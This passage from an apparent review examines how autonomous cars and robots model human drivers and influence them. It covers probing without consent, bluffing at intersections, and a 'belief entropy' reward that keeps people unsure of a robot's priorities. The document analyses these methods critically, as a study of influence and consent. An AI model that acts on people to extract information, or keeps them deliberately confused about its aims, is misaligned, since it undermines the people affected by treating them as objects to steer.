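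The results fit poorly with reading the angle as a measure of personality, as MIT CSAIL did when it titled its announcement of the work *Predicting people's driving personalities*. In one merge that the researchers describe in detail, the driver in the through lane looked selfish two seconds in and refused to leave a gap. By five seconds the driver had dropped back, and the estimate became more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed the gap and the estimate turned selfish again. Personality doesn't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle was tracking what the driver was doing.

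Two other findings support this. An angle that could change during a merge predicted better than the best constant one, though extra flexibility would probably help any model. Merging drivers were also estimated to be more competitive than the drivers around them (p < 0.002). There is no obvious reason why selfish people would be more likely to be on the ramp, so the fact that their lane is about to end seems a more likely explanation than temperament. But a constant angle still predicted considerably better than the selfish model, so something about a driver's behaviour does stay the same throughout a merge. Without laboratory scores for the same drivers, it is hard to say whether this reflects character.

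Later work mostly doesn't treat SVO as a fixed trait. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats it as a quantity that varies over time, and *SocialTraj* (2025) assumes it stays consistent only over limited horizons. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects to using a single angle at all. A reckless driver who cares little about anyone, including themselves, can get the same value as a selfish driver who cares a great deal about their own safety. These two drivers would respond very differently to a car that cut in front of them.

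### Probing in order to influence

The 2016 car probed mainly to improve its estimate. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) also uses the estimate to decide when to influence the driver. In one simulation, a driver who would like to travel at 25 metres per second is stuck behind an automated car doing about 20. If the car only observes, it estimates the driver's preferred speed at 19.86, because it is holding the driver back. If it varies its own speed and observes the response, it estimates 23.56. When the estimate is above a cutoff of 23, the car slows down and blocks the driver until they move to the faster lane. The driver changes lanes because the car has made staying behind it unpleasant, and ends up travelling about 20% faster.

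Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, combine the two jobs in one objective and add two things. One is a belief with two layers. The upper layer holds intents (aggressive, neutral or cooperative), and the lower layer holds the ways of carrying each one out, such as yielding by slowing gradually or by braking suddenly. If $\ell_{i,k}$ is how well way $k$ of carrying out intent $i$ fits the latest observation, and $w_{i,k}$ is its current weight, then the probability $\pi_i$ of the intent becomes

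$$\pi_i(t+1) = \frac{\pi_i(t)\sum_k w_{i,k}\,\ell_{i,k}}{\sum_j \pi_j(t)\sum_k w_{j,k}\,\ell_{j,k}}$$

The system can therefore recognise that a driver is yielding without having determined how. The other addition is a limit on risk. For each kind of behaviour, the planner simulates 100 futures and must keep the average cost of the worst five below a threshold.

The car chooses its controls by adding a probing term, for reducing uncertainty, to an influence term, which measures how far its predicted motion is from a target. Engineers set the targets beforehand to represent safe and cooperative behaviour. (The printed formula for the probing term has its sign reversed, so that minimising it would make the car less certain, but the text makes the intention clear.)

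In 500 simulated runs of each scenario, the method completed 96% of merges and 94% of intersection crossings, compared with 92% and 88% for the best of three rival methods. The method also merged in 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 for the fastest rival. It left smaller gaps, which Chakravarty and colleagues defend as deliberate. It failed in some dense, fast traffic, where the car had little room to probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and sometimes crashed.

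The experiment used only simulated drivers, which were deterministic and reacted predictably to probes. These conditions are close to ideal for a probing method. A real driver may ignore a nudge, misread it or resent it. The 2016 study of eight people is still better evidence of how humans react than these thousand runs.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026), a follow-up that shares two researchers with the earlier work, reduces the estimate to a single number for the driver's characteristic. The less certain the car is about that number, the larger the safety margin it keeps and the more it gains from probing, so probing fades out as the estimate improves. The method had the lowest collision rate of those compared, though at merges it had only one fewer collision than the runner-up (6 against 7 in 500 runs). In a test that removed parts of the system, a version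 with fixed safety margins crashed less often than the full method (0.5% of runs against 0.9%) but took longer (7.9 seconds against 5.6) and completed fewer manoeuvres. In these simulations, at least, knowing more about the driver mostly improved efficiency.

### What the car ends up knowing

At the end of an encounter, the 2016 car has two probabilities that add up to one. Schwarting and colleagues' system has an angle with a confidence range around it, and the February 2026 method has about a dozen probabilities. The descriptions of an attentive or cooperative driver come from engineers and other people's driving, and the car uses the encounter only to estimate which description fits best. It learns nothing about why a driver is in a hurry or how they behave when they aren't driving.

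The estimates also do not last. The February 2026 algorithm resets every intent to equal probability at the start of each run. In a simulated merge by Schwarting and colleagues, the estimated angle settled near its true value while the two cars were competing for space, then drifted away from it once they separated. None of these methods includes a step for recognising a driver from an earlier encounter.

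A car could easily store its final estimate of a driver under a code derived from the licence plate and start from that estimate the next time it encountered the plate. The benefit would depend on what it had estimated. A record that someone was distracted on one trip could make the next forecast worse, whereas a preferred speed or following distance might stay accurate for years. A fleet that pooled such records could use the same few numbers to build something much closer to knowledge of a person.

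### Acting on people to learn about them

The van's driver can see a nudge but has no way of knowing that it is a probe, because it looks like the start of a lane change. The 2016 reward can favour a nudge even when the car has no use for the lane, because gaining information increases the reward by itself. A driver who brakes in response has then given the car information without agreeing to, and has made room for a lane change that may never happen.

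Human drivers often test each other this way. Sadigh and colleagues introduce their method with a human driver who edges towards the next lane to see whether anyone will let them in, which most people would call ordinary driving. The other driver usually just has to brake for a moment. As with the earlier planner's moves, the automated version in most cases isn't manipulation, because the harm is slight and the driver still sees the road accurately.

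The intersection test by Chakravarty and colleagues is harder to classify. When two vehicles arrive at once and neither has right of way, the car inches forward, and the other driver takes this as a commitment to cross first and yields. If the car would have backed down had the driver kept coming, the commitment was partly a bluff. However, the method has no explicit model of what the driver believes about the car. Schwarting (2021), in *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments*, describes agents that reason about other agents' beliefs and use their own actions to influence them, which is at least the beginning of level 4.

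Leaving out the information reward would not necessarily stop a car from probing. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes explicit designs, which reward information, from implicit ones, in which the planner forecasts how its own estimates will change during the encounter. An implicit planner gets no bonus for learning, but it may still probe, because estimating whether the driver is attentive can help it choose a better move two seconds later.

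Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed. They also say that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car probes them, which would change what the probe was meant to measure.

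## How much human modelling a driving planner needs

Estimating a driver's attention or temperament takes computing time, and probing puts other people in situations they did not choose. Whether these drawbacks are justified depends partly on how well a car can drive without such estimates, and some planners do quite well with almost no knowledge of people.

### Rules for following and keeping distance

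Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 2000. It is a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\bigr), \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ their desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ their desired gap. The desired gap grows with speed and with $\Delta v$, how fast they are closing on the car ahead. The other symbols are settings: the maximum acceleration $a$, comfortable braking $b$, minimum gap $s_0$, time gap $T$, and an exponent $\delta$ that is usually 4.

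Suppose a driver wants to go 30 metres per second but is going 20, and is 40 metres behind a car moving at the same speed. With $s_0 = 2$ metres, $T = 1.5$ seconds, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ metres per second squared, the wanted gap is 32 metres. The formula gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.64 = 0.16, so the driver speeds up gently. If the car ahead were 5 metres per second slower, the wanted gap would be 67 metres and the driver would brake at about 2 metres per second squared.

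Researchers use this formula both to drive an automated car and to simulate the drivers around it. As a model of a human driver, it includes a preferred speed and gap but nothing about cars in the next lane. In the merge, a van driven by the formula would not react to the car on the ramp until that car entered the van's lane.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes even less about people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It is a set of rules that a planner has to obey, and the best known gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

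$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{acc})^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right]_+$$

The formula covers a worst case in which the front car, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes as hard as $b_{max}$. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, accelerates at $a_{acc}$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and only then brakes, at no less than $b_{min}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If both cars are doing 25 metres per second, $\rho$ is half a second, and $a_{acc}$, $b_{min}$ and $b_{max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 58 metres.

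The rule models the driver ahead with a single number, $b_{max}$, which is an upper limit on how hard they could brake. It doesn't need to predict what they will do. Lowering $b_{max}$ from 8 to 6 shortens the distance to 45 metres, so even this small assumption matters.

The distance rule makes merging difficult. In slow traffic at 5 metres per second, the same settings require about 6 metres between cars, but a gap slightly longer than the car leaves almost no space in front or behind. RSS also has a rule against reckless cutting in. A car that obeys it has to wait until the van makes room, and the distance formula doesn't help it get the van to do so.

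### A winning planner with simple forecasts

In 2023 a planner built on IDM won a competition against mostly learned rivals. The competition used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the planner, PDM-Closed, which works in a few steps:

- It forecasts that every vehicle and pedestrian will keep its current speed and direction for the next 8 seconds.
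- It generates 15 candidate paths by running IDM at five target speeds, each with three positions in the lane.
- It simulates 4 seconds of each candidate and scores it for rule-following, progress and comfort.
- It drives the best candidate, or brakes hard if it expects even that one to cause a collision within 2 seconds.

These forecasts are only level 0, but PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios, when the other vehicles reacted to it and 93 when they replayed recorded paths. Plain IDM scored 77 and 76, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73.

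The competition's winner was a hybrid that added a learned component to PDM-Closed, because part of the competition scored planners on how closely they predicted the recorded human's path. The component changed only the part of the path more than 2 seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller never used, so the winner drove the same way as PDM-Closed. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the organisers' account, also describes the best planner in the driving tests as mostly rule-based.

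Dauner and colleagues also tested the planner without the forecasts, and its score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 86. Removing either the range of speeds or the range of lane positions lowered the score less, so even very crude forecasts of other road users help. A better human model could have added at most the remaining 8 points on this test.

Driving may need more human modelling than PDM-Closed's results suggest, for two reasons. First, PDM-Closed's scoring function for choosing paths closely resembled the benchmark's, which gave it an advantage over planners trained to copy people. Second, the reactive traffic was made up of IDM drivers, which Dauner and colleagues themselves call unrealistically passive. A closed-loop test needs its own human model to move the other cars, and if that model is crude, a planner can do well with a crude model too.

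### Scenes that need another driver's cooperation

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, yet it came close to a perfect score, which suggests that the benchmark rarely required a lane change. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* by looking at the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. They found no case in which the car had to negotiate a lane change. Twenty of the low scores came from faults in the simulation, such as a car that started off the road. Eight involved simulated drivers behaving dangerously, for example by running a red light, and thirteen came from basic errors by the planner.

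They then built interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios, including construction sites, crashed cars, jaywalkers and lane changes in traffic of varying density. Some of the simulated drivers braked as soon as the car entered their lane, while others reacted only once it was fully in. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. It had no collisions, but it never reached the lane it was supposed to be in.

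It still had the best score of the existing planners tested. The best learned planners scored 25, and several hit other vehicles or left the road. Learning from recorded human driving had evidently not given them a usable understanding of these situations.

Later benchmarks improved the simulated traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) lists three kinds now used with nuPlan: recorded paths that don't react to the car, IDM drivers, and drivers controlled by a model trained on human driving. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM drivers with learned ones that yield, change lanes and steer around obstacles. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score dropped from 75 to 67, while the best learned planner's rose from 69 to 76. The score for the human driver's recorded path rose from 69 to 86, which is good evidence that the old traffic had been penalising normal driving.

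Some of the change may come from the scoring. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some nuPlan measures reward staying close to what the recorded human did, so planners that do not imitate people lose points even when they drive well. The paper's tests found this bias with ordinary IDM traffic too.

By 2025 learned planners had also caught up on the original test. *CaRL* (2025) reports scores of 93.9 with recorded traffic and 93.1 with reactive traffic, which made its planner the first purely learned one to beat PDM-Closed on both. But *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) argues that lane following with collision checks is enough to nearly solve that test, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a planner deals with people. The paper's benchmark, BehaviorBench, has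 1,000 random scenarios and 1,000 chosen for dense traffic, crossing paths and near misses.

| Test | Simulated traffic | PDM-Closed | Best purely learned planner in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14 (2023) | IDM | 92 | 72 |
| interPlan (2024) | IDM, some assertive | 42 | 25 |
| nuPlan hard set (2025) | IDM | 75 | 69 |
| nuPlan hard set (2025) | Learned from people | 67 | 76 |
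| BehaviorBench, random (2026) | IDM | 64 | 58 |
| BehaviorBench, interactive (2026) | IDM | 24 | 45 |

The benchmarks calculate scores differently, so only comparisons within the same benchmark mean much. On BehaviorBench, PDM-Closed lost 40 points when the scenes became interactive, and the learned planner lost 13.

The tests do not isolate the effect of a poor human model, because a planner that cannot change lanes will fail scenes that require it, however well it predicts people. The learned planner that scored 45 had no separate human model and had trained only against copies of itself. The best planner on the interactive scenes scored 57. It used PDM-Closed by default and switched to the learned planner when every candidate path scored zero. Even then, it checked the learned planner's proposed actions against forecasts in which everyone else kept a constant velocity. Much of PDM-Closed's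 shortfall seems to have come from making too few assertive moves.

### Paying for a better human model only when it helps

To measure the value of a human model more directly, an experiment has to keep the planner the same and change only the model. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, did this with three models:

| Model | What it assumes about the other driver | Level | Planning time |
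|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps the same speed and heading | 0 | 1 |
| Turn | Pursues their own reward and expects the car to keep a constant velocity | About 2 | About 2 |
| Theory of mind | Pursues their own reward in response to the car's actual plan | 3 | About 4 |

The planning times are relative to the naive model's. The theory-of-mind model is the Berkeley planner's leader-follower model, and the researchers again learned its weights from one person's driving.

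The car can switch models as it drives. Let $M_1$ be the model it is using and $M_2$ an alternative. It switches if

$$\left[\hat{r}(M_2) - \lambda T(M_2)\right] - \left[r(M_1) - \lambda T(M_1)\right] > 0$$

where $r$ is the reward from the next step, $\hat{r}$ is an estimate of it, $T$ is planning time and $\lambda$ is the price of computing. In the merge example from earlier, predicting the van's response raised the car's reward from −4 to −1. If that gain came in a single step and planning time rose from 1 unit to 4, the car would switch to the better model whenever $\lambda$ was below 1. Once it had merged, the better model would gain it nothing and it would switch back.

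To find $\hat{r}$, the car estimates how the better model would shift its current plan, using the slope and curvature of the reward around that plan. Making a full plan with the better model would waste the time the method is meant to save. The car moves down one model at a time, but when it considers a better model it considers the best one right away, because a dangerous situation may leave no time to move up step by step.

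Sripathy and colleagues tested this in three simulated scenarios, each with 30 different starting positions. In the scenario where cones narrowed the road ahead, they gave the car only the two models that need the least computing time, the naive model and the turn model. A car using only the naive model often misjudged who would go first. A car that switched between the two earned rewards close to those of a car that always used the turn model, while its computing time was closer to the naive model's.

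In the merge, the gap was too small for the car to enter, but the other driver would yield if the car gradually angled into the lane. Only the theory-of-mind model predicted this. The switching car used that model for the merge itself and models that need less computing before and after, when the theory-of-mind model had no advantage. Its rewards were closer to those of the full theory-of-mind planner than to those of the other models, and it needed much less computing than the full planner.

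The third scenario showed a weakness in the switching rule, which looked only one step ahead. A driver alongside wanted to enter the car's lane, and the car could help by moving forwards or back to make room. The theory-of-mind model was again the only one that represented this properly, but the reward came some time after the car made room. When computation was penalised more heavily, the car switched late and received noticeably less reward. It was also slower to switch in the merge. So a planner may need a rich human model only briefly, but it has to detect that need in time, and a model that uses less computation is not always good at doing so.

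All the drivers were simulated, and the experiment is better evidence of how much computing time a car needs than of how much it needs to know. The switching car must still keep the level 3 model available in case it needs it. Leaving the model off for most of the journey therefore does little to address concerns about what a car could do with it.

### How much data it takes to learn about people

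The Berkeley group also asked whether a car could learn about drivers without an engineer building in the assumption that drivers have aims. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared three approaches to human-robot interaction (HRI). A theory-of-mind learner assumed that the driver was maximising a reward and learned only the weights of that reward. A black-box learner used a neural network to predict the driver's actions, without assuming any reason for them. A model-free learner did not predict the driver's actions and learned by trial and error which of its own actions earned reward.

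In the test, two trucks blocked the middle and right lanes ahead of the car, and a driver was coming up behind. The car did best by merging left in front of that driver, who would slow down to make space. If it waited for the driver to pass, it lost a lot of time. The researchers chose this task because in an earlier one, where the car approached a driver from behind, most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

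| Learner | Data it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Least | Merged in front of the driver almost from the start |
| Black box, trained on a car that drove past at constant speed | – | Did not improve |
| Black box, trained on the car's own attempts | – | Did not improve |
| Black box, also given examples of ideal driving | About 10 times more | Roughly matched theory of mind |
| Model-free | Several orders of magnitude more | Never came close |

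The theory-of-mind learner's structure gave it a head start. Before the test, it and the black-box learners had been trained only on data from a person driving alone. From this data the theory-of-mind learner learned a weight for avoiding collisions, which was enough to predict that a driver would brake if the car moved in front. The data contained no examples of people reacting to anything, so the black-box learners predicted no reaction.

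More practice didn't fix this. A car that predicts no reaction waits for the driver to pass, so it never sees a driver make room, and its new data confirm its prediction. The car didn't learn that it could influence the driver until the researchers added examples of ideal driving, which they could produce because they had written the simulated driver themselves. They suggest that better exploration, or recordings of people merging in front of each other, could also provide the missing experience.

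This result is mixed evidence on whether narrow agents become manipulators. The car did not develop the ability to influence people just because it would have been useful. But one built-in assumption, that people act to avoid collisions, gave the car most of that ability before it had encountered another driver.

### Wrong predictions and good plans

So far the simulated driver had behaved exactly as the theory-of-mind learner assumed, which no real person would. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, and another planned only one step ahead. Others swerved away at the slightest sign of a lane change or panicked when a car came close behind. The most hostile version tried to stay in front of the automated car.

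The theory-of-mind car mostly kept doing well, and even with plenty of data, the black-box car caught up in many cases but did not overtake it. Accurate predictions do not explain the theory-of-mind car's success. It wrongly expected the hostile driver to slow down, so it merged in front of them. The merge was a mistake over the short distance its planner considered, but it scored higher over the whole drive than waiting would have, so the wrong prediction made up for the planner's failure to look further ahead.

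Swamy and colleagues treat this result partly as luck. In another environment the same errors could combine badly, and they expect black-box models to perform better eventually, given enough of the right data. The planner was also scored on the car's own reward, so forcing a merge in front of a hostile driver counts as a good plan. It still seems likely that more accurate predictions of people do not always produce better driving, and that a planner can influence people successfully while being wrong about them.

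### Where accuracy matters

*Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) argues that each part of a human model has to be only as accurate as the success of the interaction requires, which could help explain these mixed results. For example, a robot that hands someone dishes needs to know how the person will move their arms. A robot that helps someone make tea doesn't need to know this, but it does need to know how quickly the person will understand its movements.

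To find out which parts of human behaviour matter on the road, Markkula and Dogar suggest imagining that simple models replaced the drivers around you, and asking what the models could leave out before the drive turned out differently. In steady following, they could leave out a great deal. The surrounding cars would need to keep up with traffic and avoid braking too hard, but nobody would notice if their drivers' eye movements were wrong. The models would have to include occasional late reactions and sudden braking, because otherwise a car that relied on them would follow too closely. Markkula and Dogar think a realistic spread of speeds and braking rates might be enough for steady following.

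Merging needs much more human modelling. The simulated drivers would have to keep the same goals over time, signal their intentions, and respond to other people's signals as local custom expects. This may require theory of mind and a measure of how much drivers care about each other. Markkula and Dogar present these requirements as a hypothesis. They also warn that a learned model does not reveal which aspects of behaviour matter, so its average accuracy cannot show whether it is good enough.

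Their argument fits Sripathy and colleagues' merge well, since the extra accuracy helped only while the car was entering the lane. It also explains how IDM can be adequate for following and nearly useless for negotiating a gap. But the accuracy an interaction needs depends on what counts as success, and most of the experiments so far measured only collisions, progress and the car's reward.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) also covers the other driver's experience. The researchers put a version of the Berkeley planner into a virtual-reality simulator, where 20 people drove merges in pairs. They told participants that they were always driving with each other, but in half of each person's trials the other car was automated. There were 11 collisions in the 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in the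 400 with another person, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People spent significantly longer looking at the automated car and felt safe less often after dealing with it. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, though they didn't know that colour marked the automated ones. One complained that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

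This is a fairly small study, and the researchers had to retune the planner's reward weights for their simulator, which may have caused some of the problem. Still, it suggests that a level 3 model can be enough to complete a merge but not to make it comfortable for the other person. If the car also has to keep others comfortable, it probably needs a more detailed model of people, including how its movements look to them.

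A driving planner may need a different kind of human model more than a bigger one. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, returned to the nine pairs of drivers whose simulated merges opened this account. In their model, each driver uses the other car's motion to guess where it is going and work out the risk of a collision. Drivers don't know each other's plans or maximise a reward against each other. A driver changes plan if the risk rises above a personal threshold, and goes back to normal once it has stayed below a lower threshold for a while.

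Only those two thresholds differed between drivers. The model largely reproduced who went first, how large the gaps were and how drivers used the accelerator and brake. It collided in 29 of 990 simulated trials, compared with 28 of 990 for the human drivers. It also came to a complete stop a few times, which no human driver did. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same trials they compared the model with, so the results are stronger evidence that the model can describe these drivers than that it would predict new ones. They still suggest that a model with two numbers per person can capture much of what happens in a merge if it represents how drivers interpret each other's movements.

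### One car that smoothed a traffic jam

The clearest case of an autonomous car influencing drivers with hardly any model of them is an experiment on a real track. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern and colleagues (2018) had more than 20 cars drive around a single-lane ring 260 metres long, and asked the drivers to follow the car ahead and keep up with it. Waves of braking soon travelled around the ring, although there was no junction, lane change or obstacle to cause them. These waves arise because a driver who closes in on the car ahead brakes slightly too hard, the next driver brakes harder still, and eventually someone has to stop.

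One of the cars could control its own speed. One of its controllers aimed for a steady speed close to the average of the traffic and slowed down only when the gap in front became too short. The car let a gap open when traffic ahead sped up, so it could brake much less when that traffic slowed, and the drivers behind had less to react to. The waves faded, and most of the hard braking stopped. In the best run, fuel use across all the cars fell by about 40%.

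The controller measured the distance and speed of the car in front. It did not predict what the drivers behind it would do, though it changed their behaviour most, and it did not need to represent them as people. A trained human driver who held a steady speed on instruction also damped the traffic waves. The researchers used their own knowledge of how drivers react in a queue to choose the controller's rule.

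A ring with no exits is an easy setting for this, since nobody can overtake or cut into the gap. But the experiment shows that a car can influence drivers without predicting their response, whereas the Berkeley planner does both. The ring-road controller predicted nobody's response, so it would fail the test of intent described earlier, even though its designers intended the effect. Anyone who checked the car only for a human model would therefore have missed its influence on some 20 people, who in this case benefited.

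## Repeated encounters between drivers and influencing robots

The drivers on the ring road only had to follow the car ahead, so their opinion of the automated car mattered little. But a car that merges by edging towards another driver needs that driver to keep braking. The planners described so far treat every such encounter as the first, but a commuter who shares a road with robotaxis meets the same software every day and may learn that a car that edges over will also back off.

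### How the influence faded

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether people keep giving way. Their simulated car used leader-follower planning, as the Berkeley planner did. The car's reward rose as the human driver slowed down and fell by 10 points for a collision. The human drivers earned points for making progress and staying on the road, and lost 100 for a collision. The planner modelled the drivers as maximising this score.

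Each participant met the car 36 times: 12 on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass.

At first the car often got people to yield. By the last encounter, online participants passed it significantly more often (p < 0.001), except at the roundabout, where few had yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. In-person drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. Drivers came to expect the car's merge and ignored it or found a way round it, while the planner kept predicting that they would slow down.

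The in-person drivers had practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so the change probably didn't come only from learning the controls. But they lost only points when they crashed. On a real road, testing whether a car will back off is dangerous, so people might take longer to find out. The study also had no comparison car that behaved differently, so it is unclear how much of the change came from learning about this particular car.

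### Rewarding a robot for being hard to read

Sagheb and colleagues treat the fading as a problem and try to solve it by making the robot less predictable. They tried adding random noise to its actions, rewarding it for entering new situations, and rewarding it for keeping people unsure of its priorities. The last method, which they call belief entropy, requires a model of what the person believes about the robot.

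In this model, the person is unsure whether the robot tries to avoid collisions. Let $b^i$ be the probabilities that the person gives to the possible answers before encounter $i$. After watching the robot, the person updates them:

$$b^{i+1} \propto b^i \exp\left(R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H)\right)$$

Here $R_R$ is the total reward that the robot's behaviour would have earned if a given answer were true. An answer gains probability if it makes the robot's behaviour look sensible. The robot then maximises its ordinary reward plus a bonus for the uncertainty that the person will be left with:

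$$R_R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Ent}(b^{i+1})$$

Suppose a driver meets the same car at a merge every morning and at first thinks it equally likely to be careful (it avoids collisions) or careless (it does not). Backing off would earn a careful car 1 point and a careless car 0, and pressing on would earn the reverse. After the car backs off once, the driver is 73% sure that it is careful, and after a second time, 88%. If it backs off a third time, the driver will be 95% sure, and the entropy of the driver's belief will fall to 0.28 bits. If it presses on instead, the driver's confidence will drop back to 73%, and the entropy will be 0.84 bits. So the car will press on whenever $\lambda$ is above about 1.8, even if it loses 1 point in other ways by doing so.

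With this reward, the car reaches level 4, because its planner now includes an estimate of what the driver believes about the car and a rule for how the next encounter will change that belief. The belief-entropy car is rewarded for making the driver more uncertain about it, whereas the 2016 probing car was rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver.

Belief entropy slowed all five types of simulated driver more than the original planner or the noise did. Sagheb and colleagues then tested belief entropy on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone repeatedly flew across their path. The drone's reward rose with its forward speed and fell if it hit someone. Each person met an ordinary leader-follower drone 25 times and a belief-entropy drone 25 times.

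The ordinary drone reversed whenever someone came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between a longer distance and a shorter one, and it spent significantly less time reversing (p < 0.001). That test counted encounters rather than people, which overstates the certainty because there were only 11 people. The ordinary drone reversed more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The experiment is decent evidence that the unpredictable drone reversed less, but weak evidence that it did so by preventing an increase in reversing over repeated encounters.

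Belief entropy comes closer to manipulation than the earlier planners did. The drone's reward did penalise collisions, and the planner benefited when people doubted this. However, a robot can be unpredictable without deceiving anyone. A footballer who varies the direction of penalty kicks doesn't mislead anyone about wanting to score, and the tactic works even if the goalkeeper knows about it. Similarly, the drone might keep part of its advantage if people knew that it would always stop in time but didn't know when.

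### A learned code for the other agent's strategy

The belief entropy method relies on a term that engineers wrote into the reward. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that influence over repeated encounters can arise without such a term. The system in that paper was also not given a model of the other agent's reward or beliefs.

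Instead, a neural network (the encoder) reads the robot's record of the last encounter: what it observed, what it did and what reward it got. It compresses this into a code of eight numbers, $z$, which stands for the strategy the other agent will use next time. Nobody labels the strategies. A second network has to predict what the robot will experience in the next encounter from the code, so the code becomes useful only if it captures how the other agent is about to behave. The robot then learns by trial and error which actions to take for each code, and maximises its reward over all encounters:

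$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later encounters count for less. What the robot does in encounter $i$ affects the other agent's next strategy, $z^{i+1}$, and some strategies allow the robot more reward than others. The robot can therefore gain more overall by doing slightly worse in one encounter if this leads the other agent to a more favorable strategy in the next. Xie and colleagues give the example of a car that first builds a speeding driver's trust so that the driver will slow down with it later, near roadworks.

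They tested the method on air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a save, and the blocker got a bonus for saves on the left. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, one that learned without a code stopped 44%, and one that used the full method stopped 91%. The full method also got the striker to shoot left 41% of the time, whereas a version that maximised only the current encounter's reward left the shots evenly spread. The full method's average reward was 1.15 per shot, against 1.0 for that version.

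In the driving simulations, where the robot had to pass another car, the two versions performed the same. Every strategy the other driver might adopt was equally good for the robot, so it had nothing to gain by influencing the driver's choice. This suggests that a machine learns to influence another agent only if that agent's strategies differ in value to the machine and the machine gets credit for what happens in later encounters. Removing that credit is a fairly simple precaution, although the machine could still influence people within a single encounter.

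There is little evidence about people. Xie and colleagues tested only the short-sighted version against a human, an expert player, and it stopped 29 of 40 shots. The full method had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, so it failed too often when a person's shots were imperfect.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, point out that the method assumes everyone changes strategy by the same fixed rules. But when a robot keeps choosing green blocks, a cooperative partner may start choosing green too, while a competitive one switches to orange, and either may later change how they treat the robot. Their system learns several sets of rules and estimates which one currently applies. In a game of tag and a tower-building task with real people, it earned higher rewards than earlier methods.

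### Planning for people who change their rules

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, put these ideas into one model with two layers:

$$u_H^t = \pi_H(x^t, z^t), \qquad z^{t+1} = g_s(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The strategy $z$ might be "drive defensively". The rules $\phi$, such as "if the car merges in front of me, slow down", determine how the strategy changes. After enough merges the driver may adopt a new rule, such as "if the car merges in front of me, get past it". The robot can see the vehicles but not $z$ or $\phi$, so it maintains probabilities for both and uses them to plan.

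The older methods are special cases of this two-layer model. The Berkeley planner sets $z$ to the car's own plan, which it assumes the driver knows, and leaves out $\phi$. The method of Xie and colleagues learns $z$ but keeps $\phi$ fixed. A planner that uses both layers can predict that merging today will teach the driver to get around the car tomorrow, and may therefore decide not to merge. Planning further ahead can make a car less pushy, though the purpose is to preserve the car's influence.

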